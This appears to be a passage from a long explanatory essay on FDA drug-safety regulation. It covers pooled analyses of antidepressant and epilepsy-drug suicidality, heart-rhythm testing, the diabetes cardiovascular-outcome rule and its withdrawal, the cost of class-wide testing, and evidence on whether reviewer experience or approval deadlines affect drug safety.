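At the September FDA hearing, Mosholder compared his results with the agency's new ones. By then the FDA also had data from the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), a trial of fluoxetine funded by the National Institute of Mental Health. The table gives the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, so 1 means no difference.

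| Trials | Mosholder's analysis | New analysis, without TADS | New analysis, with TADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs and conditions | 1.9 | 1.8 | just under 2 |
| SSRIs for depression | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Citalopram | 2.5 | 1.4 | no change |
| Fluoxetine | just under 1 | just under 1 | 1.5 |
| Paroxetine | 2.2 | 2.7 | no change |
| Sertraline | 2.5 | 1.5 | no change |
| Venlafaxine | 1.8 | 5 | no change |

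The overall ratio barely changed, so the companies' labels were good enough to show that the drugs carried an excess risk on average. The labels were much less reliable for comparing drugs. Venlafaxine went from one of the lower ratios to the highest, while sertraline's ratio fell by a full point because of one additional case on placebo. The new analysis also counted patients instead of patient-years and ignored events more than a day after treatment ended, so reclassification did not cause all of these changes.

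Nobody could have known beforehand that the overall figure would hold up. Of the 95 events that the Columbia experts judged definitely suicidal, 34 were not among those Mosholder had emphasised. The larger sample reduced the role of chance, but without consistent labels the FDA could not have known whether it was counting the same thing in every company's trials.

### The pooled result

Tarek Hammad, the FDA reviewer who carried out the new analysis, published it with Laughren and Judith Racoosin in 2006. They combined 24 trials of nine drugs, with 4,582 patients. Sixteen trials tested the drugs for depression, and the rest tested them for obsessive-compulsive disorder, anxiety disorders or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The trials lasted between 4 and 16 weeks and averaged about 190 patients.

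About 4 percent of patients on a drug had a suicidal event, compared with 2 percent on placebo. The risk ratio was 1.95 for all drugs and conditions (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98) and 1.66 for SSRIs in the depression trials (1.02 to 2.68). Both intervals exclude 1, so both results are statistically significant, though the second is only barely so. By the paper's estimate, short-term treatment would cause suicidality in one to three of every 100 patients treated.

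The individual trials were far less clear. Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Explain Route To Antidepressant Warnings* (2006) reported that their risk ratios ranged from 0.30 to 10.15. Only TADS, with a ratio of 4.62, was statistically significant on its own. Without TADS, the pooled result for SSRIs in depression was no longer significant, because its confidence interval included 1. The pooled ratio for all drugs and conditions was significant even without TADS, so the companies' own trials were enough to establish the broader finding.

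In 17 of the trials, doctors had regularly scored patients on depression scales that included a question about suicide. By this measure, patients on the drugs were no more likely than those on placebo to develop suicidality or have it worsen, with risk ratios of 0.93 and 0.92. Hammad and his colleagues could not explain why this result differed from the one based on reported events. Patients on the drugs may have been more likely to tell staff about suicidal thoughts, perhaps because side effects brought them into contact more often. The scales may also have missed brief crises between appointments. The Columbia experts could not settle the question because they could classify only events that someone had written down.

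The advisers were not unanimous, but the FDA followed their recommendation for a boxed warning. The warning covered all antidepressants, including some that the agency had not analyzed, and advised doctors to see young patients weekly for the first four weeks of treatment, every two weeks for the next four, and again after 12 weeks. The agency soon softened the wording. Pink Sheet's *Revised Antidepressant Labeling Drops Language On Suicide Causality* reported that the FDA had removed a statement that a causal role for the drugs "has been established" and specified that the evidence came from short-term studies.

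### What could one company have found alone?

Some companies could have found a problem in their own drugs, and were held back less by a lack of data than by having no reason to look. When Mosholder combined GlaxoSmithKline's trials of paroxetine in children, using the company's own labels, he found a statistically significant excess of suicidal events. GlaxoSmithKline could have done the same calculation. Wyeth's two trials of venlafaxine also suggested a risk, and after the reclassification venlafaxine was the only drug with a significant excess when analyzed separately.

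Eli Lilly's own trials of fluoxetine, by contrast, were reassuring, and only a publicly funded trial suggested otherwise. The ratios for sertraline and citalopram were above 1, but they were based on so few events that chance could easily explain them. Each company could reasonably have concluded that paroxetine had a problem and its own drug did not.

Outsiders were hardly better placed to find the risk. The *BMJ* review found only six placebo-controlled trials of newer antidepressants in depressed children in refereed journals, while the FDA had reviewed 15 such trials from companies alone. The published articles could also be misleading, as the one on study 329 was.

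The finding that suicidality was a risk across the whole group of drugs therefore counts as pooled knowledge, because no company could have reached it alone. But Hammad and his colleagues cautioned that they could not validly compare the nine drugs with one another, so the FDA could tell doctors that the average risk was real but not which antidepressant was safest.

### Later evidence on the risk

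A 2007 meta-analysis by Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues covered 27 trials in young people, including some that the FDA had not used, and found a smaller effect than the FDA had. Across all conditions, the drugs raised the share of patients with suicidal thoughts or attempts by 0.7 percentage points, or about one additional patient in 143. The difference was significant only when the researchers combined depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and other anxiety disorders. They also found that many more patients benefited from the drugs than became suicidal because of them.

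The FDA then studied the risk in adults. Mosholder had already noted that GlaxoSmithKline's adult trials of paroxetine showed no clear excess of suicidality, which suggested that age mattered. In 2009 Marc Stone and colleagues at the agency published an analysis of 372 trials with nearly 100,000 adults. Among people under 25, suicidality tended to be higher on the drugs. Among those aged 25 to 64 it was somewhat lower on the drugs, and among those over 65 it was much lower. An average across all ages would have hidden the risk to young people. The FDA's advisers had seen the pattern earlier, and Pink Sheet's *FDA Should Add Age Modification To Antidepressant Suicidality Warning, Committee Says* reported that they wanted the label to reflect it.

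In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to people under 25. It also added a reminder that depression itself raises the risk of suicide, which Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* called an unusual move. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object that the evidence for extending the warning was not statistically significant. Their objection is reasonable for young adults, because the confidence interval for suicidal thoughts and behaviour combined narrowly included 1, but they are wrong to treat the 2004 finding in children the same way.

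Some psychiatrists object to combining passing suicidal thoughts with serious attempts in one measure. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) argues that this obscures the gravest danger, because suicidal thoughts predict later suicide poorly. The paper reviewed 13 studies, most of which tracked individual patients, and found an overall protective effect in adults and no increase in suicide deaths among young people. But many of these studies compared people who took antidepressants with people who did not, and one group may have been more ill than the other. Randomised trials avoid that problem, but they usually exclude actively suicidal patients and are far too small to measure suicide deaths. The FDA's finding and the reassuring evidence on deaths could both be correct.

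### Did the warning cause harm?

Even an accurate warning can do harm if it frightens people away from treatment they need, and Stephen Soumerai, a professor of population medicine at Harvard, believes that this one did. *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (Psychiatric News, 2020) describes a study in which he and his colleagues found that suicides among young people rose after the warnings. In a later review of the research, they reported that depression care fell while suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs increased. The Hospitalist quotes Soumerai as saying that the consistency of the harms "indicate this is not a coincidence". In 2014, Richard Friedman, a psychiatrist at Weill Cornell Medicine, called on the FDA to remove the warning.

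The evidence that treatment fell is stronger than the evidence that suicides rose as a result. New diagnoses of depression in young people had been rising for years. After the warning they dropped sharply, and The Hospitalist reports that primary care doctors diagnosed 44 percent fewer cases. Slow social change can't easily explain a sudden break in a steady trend, and a warning about a drug would obviously discourage prescriptions. Suicide is rarer and has many causes, so a later rise in suicides is harder to attribute to the warning.

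Diane Wysowski, an FDA epidemiologist, had explained the difficulty at the September 2004 hearing. Defenders of antidepressants were then pointing to countries where suicide rates had fallen as prescriptions rose. Wysowski replied that such trends could be coincidental, since changes in the economy, counselling or access to guns might also affect suicide. She added that a drug could raise the risk for the young people who took it even while the national rate was falling. The same objection applies to a rise in suicides after the warning.

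*Duty to Warn* (2020) argues that the evidence justified the boxed warning. This is compatible with part of Soumerai's case, because they partly address different questions. The trials measured what happened to young people who received a drug or a placebo under close observation. Soumerai is concerned with young people who never saw a doctor or received no treatment. They do not appear in any company's submission, so pooling more trials would not show how many there were or what happened to them.

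The warning was still in force in mid-2026, according to patient guidance in Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants*. Cato's writers called for its removal that spring, while in May the US health department announced a plan to curb what it considers the overprescribing of psychiatric drugs, with deprescribing among its aims (HHS, 2026). epocrates' *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels* (2026) reported that in January the FDA asked makers of the newer weight-loss injections to delete their suicidality warnings, after a review of 91 placebo-controlled trials found no increased risk. In October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a new, more prominent boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour for the leaflets that antidepressant patients receive, and said it expected companies to put a safety card in or on each box.

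## When does a problem in some firms' drugs bring new tests for all?

The boxed warning on antidepressants covered even drugs that the FDA had not analyzed. It was a class-wide requirement, meaning a test, warning or duty that a regulator imposes on every product of a kind because of evidence from some of them. Such a rule can protect patients before a danger has shown up in each drug, but it can also burden makers of harmless drugs, because products of the same kind differ.

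### From a signal to a rule

When a possible safety problem appears in one drug, FDA staff can search their files for the same problem in other drugs or ask the makers for comparable data, as they did with antidepressants. They then have to decide which products share the risk. The group may be drugs with similar chemistry, all drugs for one disease, or nearly every new medicine that enters the bloodstream. Choosing the group is often the hardest step, and it would be for AI models too. The agency then has three main ways to act.

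The FDA can issue guidance on the evidence it expects from firms. Although guidance is not binding, the agency's guideline on heart rhythm warned that failing to assess a drug's heart rhythm risk adequately could justify delaying or refusing approval.

The agency can also require label changes. Before 2007, it mostly had to negotiate the wording with each firm. That year, the FDA Amendments Act let it order a change in response to new safety information, after giving the firm 30 days to propose wording or explain why no change was needed.

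The same Act allowed the FDA to require studies of a drug after approving it, which addressed a common problem. *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies* (2008) points out that companies often plan large trials for after approval but lose urgency once the drug is on sale. The Act expressly lets the FDA base this requirement on information about chemically or pharmacologically related drugs, so the FDA can make one firm run a trial because of a problem in another firm's drug.

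### Heart-rhythm testing

In 1989 doctors at a naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, recognised the first case of a dangerous heart rhythm linked to terfenadine, a popular allergy drug. *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* calls the case a landmark because it alerted doctors that apparently harmless drugs unrelated to the heart could disturb its rhythm. The patient, a 39-year-old woman who kept fainting, had also taken the antifungal ketoconazole, according to the FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use*. Ketoconazole slows the breakdown of terfenadine, which then builds up in the blood.

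Her heart was taking too long to reset electrically between beats. Doctors measure this time as the QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and correct it for heart rate. A long interval can lead to torsade de pointes, a rapid, irregular heartbeat that sometimes kills.

Astemizole, a similar allergy drug from another company, carried the same danger. In July 1992, the FDA announced a boxed warning for it two weeks after terfenadine's, Pink Sheet reported. But in 1997 the agency proposed to ban only terfenadine. A hospital pharmacist quoted in *If terfenadine is banned, why not astemizole, too?* (1997) called the drugs "two peas in a pod". One difference was that terfenadine had a safer replacement, fexofenadine. Johnson & Johnson voluntarily took astemizole off the market about a year after terfenadine's withdrawal, according to *Drug-drug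 interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*.

The body converts terfenadine into fexofenadine, an allergy drug that does not delay the heart's resetting, so allergy drugs were the wrong class to single out. *Iatrogenic QT Abnormalities and Fatal Arrhythmias* describes how companies also withdrew or restricted an antibiotic, a stomach drug and an antipsychotic after deaths from abnormal heart rhythms. Most of the dangerous drugs blocked hERG, a potassium channel in heart cells. Since any small molecule might do this, regulators decided to test nearly all of them. Much of the evidence came from published cases and reports of side effects, so an attentive outsider could have seen the pattern without any firm's confidential files.

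### The 10-millisecond threshold

Regulators and drug companies from several regions agreed on a common test through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The FDA adopted it in 2005 as *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential*. Torsade is so rare that trials seldom record a case, even with drugs known to cause it, so the guideline uses the QT interval as an early sign, much as reviewers use bilirubin to anticipate liver failure.

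In a "thorough QT study", researchers record the ECGs of healthy volunteers who take the new drug, usually including doses well above the normal one. Other volunteers, or the same ones at another time, take a placebo or a drug known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study cannot detect the known drug's effect, then finding no effect from the new drug is little evidence that it has none.

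At each time point, researchers subtract the average change on placebo from the average change on the drug, and take the largest difference. The study is negative if the upper limit of the one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds. Suppose the largest difference is 4 milliseconds, with a standard error of 2:

4 + 1.645 × 2 ≈ 7.3 milliseconds

This study is negative. If the difference were 7 milliseconds, the upper limit would be 10.3 and the study would be positive, even though the best estimate is below 10.

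The threshold is meant to give reasonable assurance that a drug's true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds. Drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause torsade, although the FDA acknowledged that the added risk might be too small to detect. The evidence was inconclusive for effects between 5 and 20 milliseconds, and the danger was substantially greater above 20. A positive result therefore leads to closer heart monitoring in later trials rather than automatic rejection.

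The FDA's *Impact Story*, an account of its research on the test, reports that no new drug has left the market over this risk since the test became mandatory. That doesn't show how many withdrawals the test prevented, because companies also got better at avoiding molecules that block hERG. The test also raises false alarms. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval but also act on other channels in ways that steady the heart, and the agency concedes it probably still treats some safe drugs as risky.

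The FDA has gradually made exceptions. Under its *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), issued in October, antibodies and large targeted proteins generally need no thorough QT study, because they are unlikely to block the channel. Makers of other drugs can often use ECGs from early trials instead, if those trials reached high enough doses. A maker can thus avoid the thorough study by showing why the usual mechanism doesn't apply or by measuring the effect another way.

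### Rosiglitazone and the diabetes rule

People with type 2 diabetes have a higher risk of heart disease, which is their leading cause of death. Yet before 2008 the FDA approved diabetes drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar. Trials were usually short and tended to exclude people with heart disease, according to *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes*.

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined the results of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. They found that patients on the drug had a 43 percent higher risk of heart attack and a 64 percent higher risk of death from cardiovascular causes (FDA 2018). Many of the trials had never appeared in a journal. Nissen and Wolski found them on a public register that GlaxoSmithKline had to set up under its settlement with New York over paroxetine.

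The company had given the FDA a similar analysis in 2006, so both already knew of the possible risk. The signal came from one firm's trials of one drug, so finding it required no comparison with a competitor's files. Outsiders were able to publicize it because a court settlement had made the data available.

Nissen had also helped find an earlier signal in 2005, when he and colleagues combined five trials of muraglitazar, an experimental diabetes drug, using documents that the FDA had released for a public meeting. Death, heart attack or stroke had occurred in 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug (1.5 percent), compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups (0.7 percent). The FDA's advisers had seen the same trials and recommended approval, but muraglitazar never reached the market.

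In early 2008 the FDA was still cautious about a general rule, warning in a draft guidance that requiring proof of a heart benefit before approval, when there was no sign of harm, could delay many effective drugs. That July its outside advisers called for more assessment of heart risk. In December, in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the agency asked every maker of a new drug for type 2 diabetes to rule out an unacceptable increase in heart risk, even if the drug's own trials had raised no concern.

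The rule used the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio. A firm had to show that this limit was below 1.8 before it could apply for approval. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the firm generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3, and the 2007 Act made that trial compulsory. If the limit was already below 1.3, the firm usually did not need another heart trial.

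The two limits demand very different amounts of data. In a trial with two equal groups and d heart events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is roughly 2/√d. A firm with a harmless drug that wants a 90 percent chance of showing that the ratio is below a limit L therefore needs about:

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln L)²

| Upper limit to rule out | Events needed |
|---|---|
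| 1.8 | 122 |
| 1.5 | 256 |
| 1.3 | 611 |

The pre-approval trial of semaglutide, a newer diabetes drug, aimed for at least 122 events. The programmes submitted before the rule had far fewer. In 2008, the FDA counted 40 heart events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Even if those events had split evenly between equal groups, none of the three programmes could have ruled out a ratio of 1.8, which takes at least 45 events.

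The FDA also asked firms to enrol older and sicker patients, run longer trials and have independent experts classify heart events without knowing who had received the drug. It had needed to reclassify events years afterwards with antidepressants, but this time it set the method in advance.

The rule covered drugs that worked in many different ways, so it did not depend on their sharing rosiglitazone's chemistry. All of them lacked proper testing for heart risk. That was a sound reason to ask every firm for better evidence, though not to suspect every drug.

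### What the diabetes trials found

By October 2018 firms had completed eight trials under the rule, and none showed an excess of the main heart events, usually heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. The trials of saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 such events, so these results were far more reliable than the earlier counts.

The saxagliptin trial, with 16,492 patients, found a different problem. About 3.5 percent of patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent on placebo. A trial of alogliptin, a drug in the same class, showed an increase of similar size, but it was not statistically significant. That trial was shorter, and the FDA could not tell whether a longer one would have confirmed the risk. A trial of sitagliptin, an older drug in the class, found no increase.

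In 2016 the FDA added heart-failure warnings only to the labels of saxagliptin and alogliptin. In 2017 it added a more limited caution to sitagliptin's label, noting that trials had linked two other drugs in its class to heart failure. Doctors could then learn of the possible class risk without the label attributing it to sitagliptin, whose own trial had been reassuring.

The trial of empagliflozin, required by a rule meant to detect harm, showed an unexpected benefit. Among about 7,000 patients with heart disease, 3.7 percent of those on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9 percent on placebo. Heart attacks fell little and strokes may have increased, so the benefit came mainly from fewer deaths. In late 2016 the FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular deaths. Similar findings for other drugs helped change treatment guidelines, according to the *Report from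 the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*.

Canagliflozin, which works the same way as empagliflozin, also reduced heart events, but its trials found more amputations, mostly of toes and parts of the foot. The FDA gave canagliflozin alone a boxed warning in 2017, then removed the box in 2020 but kept a less prominent warning. The empagliflozin trial had found no such increase, but it was shorter and had recorded amputations differently, so the agency could not tell whether the drugs themselves differed in risk.

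Rosiglitazone's apparent heart risk was a poor guide even to the risk of pioglitazone, the drug most closely related to it. Both act on the same receptor, but *Clinical implications of cardiovascular outcome trials in type 2 diabetes* gives a ratio of 0.84 for heart attack, stroke and death in pioglitazone's main trial, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.98. As a secondary result, this is weaker evidence of benefit, but it made a large increase in risk unlikely. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone, after independent researchers re-examined a large trial and found no more heart attacks with rosiglitazone than with standard diabetes drugs. The safety signal that led to the rule may have been wrong, or at least exaggerated.

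### Why the FDA withdrew the diabetes rule

In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether all new diabetes drugs should still have to rule out excess heart risk, even without a warning sign. The advisers voted 10 to 9 that they should, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Many favoured replacing the two limits with a single pre-approval limit, such as 1.5.

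The advisers also discussed whether results for one drug should count for the rest of its class. Most thought each drug needed its own assessment, because nobody knew how the drugs affected the heart. A few would have accepted reassuring results from a similar drug if the new drug's own trials showed no warning sign.

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the rule and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The agency explained that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks or similar events, and that its advisers wanted trials after approval to depend on signs of risk from the drug itself. The draft instead asks for broader safety data on every drug: at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment in late-stage trials, including 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease, 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease and 600 over the age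 of 65.

This approach accepts more uncertainty about heart risk. In the saxagliptin trial, patients had about 3.5 heart events per 100 patient-years. At that rate, 4,000 patient-years on a drug and as many on placebo would produce about 280 events, enough to rule out a ratio of 1.5 but not 1.3. Most patients in ordinary diabetes trials are healthier, so they would have fewer events. But the drugs would still be tested more extensively than those approved before 2008. After so many reassuring trials, it was reasonable to demand less proof from the next firm, although a new type of drug could still be an exception.

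### Suicidality warnings beyond antidepressants

The FDA used the same approach for epilepsy drugs as for antidepressants. Doctors also prescribe many epilepsy drugs for pain or psychiatric conditions. Early analyses of several of these drugs had suggested that patients taking them had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than patients on placebo. In March 2005 the agency asked the manufacturers for data from their controlled trials.

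The analysis combined 199 trials of 11 drugs, with nearly 44,000 patients. An estimated 0.43 percent of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 0.24 percent on placebo. That is about one additional case for every 530 patients treated. The risk ratio was 1.8, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.7. Four patients on the drugs died by suicide and none on placebo, which is too few to draw any conclusion about suicide itself.

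In December 2008, the same month as the diabetes guidance, the FDA used its new powers to require a warning on all epilepsy drugs. Its advisers had opposed a boxed warning, and the agency did not require one. Only lamotrigine and topiramate had shown a significant increase in risk when analyzed individually, and the estimates for carbamazepine and valproate were below 1. But the agency reasoned that the risk probably applied to the whole group, because it appeared in drugs that worked in different ways and in patients with different illnesses.

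The class-wide warning was defensible because there were fewer than 200 events across the 11 drugs, so the average across them deserved considerable weight. But with so few events, the FDA also could not rule out real differences between the drugs. Switching a patient to carbamazepine because of its low estimate might not have lowered their risk. The warning, however, might have discouraged a patient from taking a drug that carried no added risk, and untreated epilepsy can also kill.

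To get better evidence from future trials, the agency proposed in 2012 draft guidance that firms ask participants directly about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in all trials of psychiatric and epilepsy drugs, and of other neurological drugs that act on the brain. It recommended a standard questionnaire developed by Kelly Posner's group at Columbia, whose experts had reclassified the antidepressant cases. If every firm asks the same questions, later comparisons depend less on what patients happen to mention.

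Regulators can also remove a warning when better evidence arrives. After reports of suicidal behaviour among people taking varenicline or bupropion to stop smoking, the FDA gave both drugs boxed warnings in 2009 and required their makers to run a trial. The trial enrolled about 8,000 smokers, half of them with a history of psychiatric illness, and found no significant increase in serious psychiatric events. The FDA removed the boxed warnings in 2016. It later asked makers of weight-loss injections to drop their suicidality warnings, too.

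### The cost of testing every product

By the FDA's account, companies had run about 450 thorough QT studies for more than $1 billion in total, an average of over $2 million each. In *FDA's insights* (2025), FDA scientists Ji, Johannesen and Garnett examined 424 reports on QT testing that the agency had reviewed since 2016. Only 70, about one in six, involved drugs that lengthened the QT interval. The share of reports that came from thorough QT studies fell from 75 percent in 2016 to 41 percent in 2023, as firms increasingly used data from early trials. Newer statistical methods also cut the typical number of participants by 35 to 67 percent, depending on the design.

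It is doubtful that the original rule was worth its cost. Bouvy and Koopmanschap modelled its effect on a typical antipsychotic that lengthens the QT interval, and estimated that the rule cost about €2.4 million per sudden cardiac death prevented. It did not look worthwhile in any of their variations on the model. Most of the expense came from ECG monitoring of patients who took the drug, not from the initial study. A model of one drug cannot settle the value of a rule for all drugs, but it shows that the cost of a test includes everything doctors do in response to the result.

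The diabetes trials required far more patients and time. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that Robert Heine, who led diabetes drug development at Eli Lilly, acknowledged the rule might double development costs. G. Alexander Fleming, a former FDA regulator quoted in AJMC's *Cardiovascular outcomes trials now a mainstay of ADA sessions*, estimated the delay at three to four years and questioned the trials for drugs in classes where no other drug had shown a problem. Both estimates came from people close to the industry, and the FDA still approved 13 new non-insulin diabetes drugs in the decade after the rule. But Takeda had applied for approval of alogliptin before the rule existed, and the drug did not reach the American market until 2013, about five years later.

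Delay and monitoring leave records, so their effects are easier to measure than the loss from drugs that companies abandon. Ji and colleagues report scientists' concern that the focus on the QT interval may lead firms to drop promising drugs, choose inferior ones or overlook other dangers.

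## Does seeing many applications make FDA safety decisions better?

The antidepressant and diabetes findings came from formal analyses that combined many trials. Pooling is also supposed to work less formally, by improving reviewers' judgement as they see more applications. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The closest thing to a direct test found no clear link between reviewers' years at the FDA and the later safety of the drugs they reviewed. There is more evidence that hurried reviews lead to more safety problems, though the FDA disputes some of it.

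### What a direct test would need

A convincing test would compare reviewers with different amounts of experience, assign applications to them as if by lottery, and record what harm the drugs later did. The lottery matters because managers may give the hardest cases to their most experienced staff. Suppose that when novices review drugs, 10 percent of ordinary drugs and 40 percent of difficult ones later turn out to have a serious problem. Experienced reviewers cut both figures by a quarter, to 7.5 and 30 percent. But 70 percent of their drugs are difficult, compared with 20 percent of the novices' drugs. The share of drugs with a serious problem is then:

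- experienced reviewers: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 7.5 ≈ 23 percent
- novices: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 percent

The better reviewers would have the worse record.

The test would also need many drugs. A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues found significant safety events after approval for about a third of new drugs, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. If experienced reviewers could reduce that share to a quarter, a study would need about 460 drugs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 1,034 new drugs that the FDA had approved over 58 years, so even with a perfect lottery, an answer could take decades.

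Downing's figure is a rough measure of what review misses, but it cannot show whether experience helps because it doesn't compare reviewers. It can include harms too rare for any trial to reveal, and it would rise if the FDA became better at finding problems after approval. It also leaves out the dangerous drugs that reviewers kept off the market.

### Reviewers' experience and later side effects

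The study closest to this question is a doctoral dissertation in accounting. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) linked the careers of 724 FDA reviewers to 1,121 approved applications from 2009 to 2019, and measured safety by the number of side-effect reports the FDA received about each drug. Yang compared drugs from the same company and adjusted for factors such as the year of approval and the number of Medicare patients who took the drug.

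Each additional year a reviewer had spent at the agency was associated with 0.4 percent more reports (standard error 0.3). Ten additional years corresponds to about 4 percent more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 percent fewer to 10 percent more. Taken at face value, this interval rules out a large benefit from experience.

But Yang was studying reviewers who leave for industry, and included experience only to adjust for it. Applications were not assigned at random. The median review team had six members, who all shared the same outcome, so even an excellent reviewer might barely affect it. The FDA would not release records on drugs it had not approved, so the study could not detect the main benefit of experience if that benefit comes from stopping dangerous drugs.

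Drugs reviewed by someone with a senior title, such as team leader or director, had about 9 percent fewer reports. Experience may explain this, or the FDA may promote its best people, and the two explanations are hard to separate. If reviewers earn promotion partly through what they learn on the job, comparing people with the same title leaves out some of the value of their extra years.

About a fifth of the reviewers left to join drug companies. The drugs they had reviewed at the FDA drew about 10 percent more reports than other reviewers' drugs, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The excess was concentrated among senior staff, which Yang interprets as leniency towards possible future employers. After hiring former reviewers, however, companies had fewer reports on their later drugs. Reviewing may teach people something useful about safety, although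 a company that hires former regulators may also be taking more care in other ways. Knowledge that a reviewer gained from many firms' applications can end up helping only one of them.

### Familiarity with one firm

FDA staff also inspect factories, where experience can apparently do harm. Ball, Siemsen and Shah studied medical device makers and found that a firm's risk of a recall was 21 percent higher when the same investigator inspected it a second time, and 57 percent higher after a third visit, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. According to a press release in Design World's *Study* (2017), rotating inspectors could reduce recalls by 100 a year, or 20 percent.

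An investigator who knows the staff may inspect less carefully, or may keep overlooking the same faults. The FDA may also send the same investigator back to plants with known problems, which would make repeat visits look worse than they are.

Pooling depends on seeing many firms rather than one firm many times, so the result does not count against it. Rotation would let each investigator compare more plants, and more than one investigator would see each plant. But the result does show that years of service are a poor measure of useful experience. Two investigators with ten years each may have learned very different things, depending on whether they visited five plants or fifty.

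### Deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to review nine out of ten applications within a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance over existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months until Congress cut it to 10.

The deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such rush before the deadlines existed.

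They then examined 337 new drugs from the deadline era. Approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later boxed warning by 3.3 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.9. Both results are statistically significant, but the sizes of the effects are very uncertain. The reported standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

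The FDA had already disputed an earlier version of this finding, which Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published in 2008. Janet Woodcock, who led the agency's drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready" and called the deadlines guidelines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them but said that the agency's own records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after the corrections, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the others.

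Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, did not rely on official deadlines. They found that 15 percent of American drug approvals came in December, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. No rule requires this, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported side effects than comparable drugs. The pattern also appeared in Europe, where the evidence was statistically stronger.

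The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to have timed their applications for a December decision. The researchers concluded that regulators were trying to finish pending reviews before the holidays. They acknowledged that two other papers had challenged the robustness of the findings on official deadlines. They also noted that if regulators are usually too cautious, quicker approval might help patients on balance, even with more side effects.

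If the December effect is real, experience does not fully protect against haste, since reviewers know as much in December as they did in November. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that rushed reviewers may cut short their work on labels and consult outside advisers less often. Knowledge of other drugs might be most useful at those stages, for instance in recognising that a new drug needs the same warning as an older one.

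### What reviewers can learn from their decisions

Experience improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong. For drug reviewers, this feedback is slow and one-sided. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and can threaten the agency's funding, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. If a drug never reaches the market, as with tasosartan, reviewers do not learn whether stopping it was right.

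Carpenter and colleagues also looked at how many drugs for the same disease the FDA had approved before. Later drugs for a disease needed more new warnings, though they should have needed fewer if familiarity with the disease made the FDA's decisions safer. The odds of a new boxed warning rose by 56 percent for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of earlier drugs. Withdrawals showed no clear trend.

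This is weak evidence that experience fails to help, because a drug in a large class is more likely to get a class-wide warning like the one on antidepressants. More warnings may mean that the agency learned more about the class, not that it reviewed the drug badly.

### Hiring and turnover

The fees that brought deadlines also paid for more reviewers. In *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), the US health department's inspector general reported that fees had added about 700 employees in ten years. Both companies and reviewers called the agency's expertise a key asset, but the reviewers were under constant time pressure. So the law gave the FDA more people who could build up experience, while leaving them less freedom over how long to spend on each drug.

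Rapid hiring also lowers average experience for a while. During one earlier expansion, 38 percent of staff in the FDA's drug centre had worked there for less than two years, according to Pink Sheet's *CDER's Generational Shift*.

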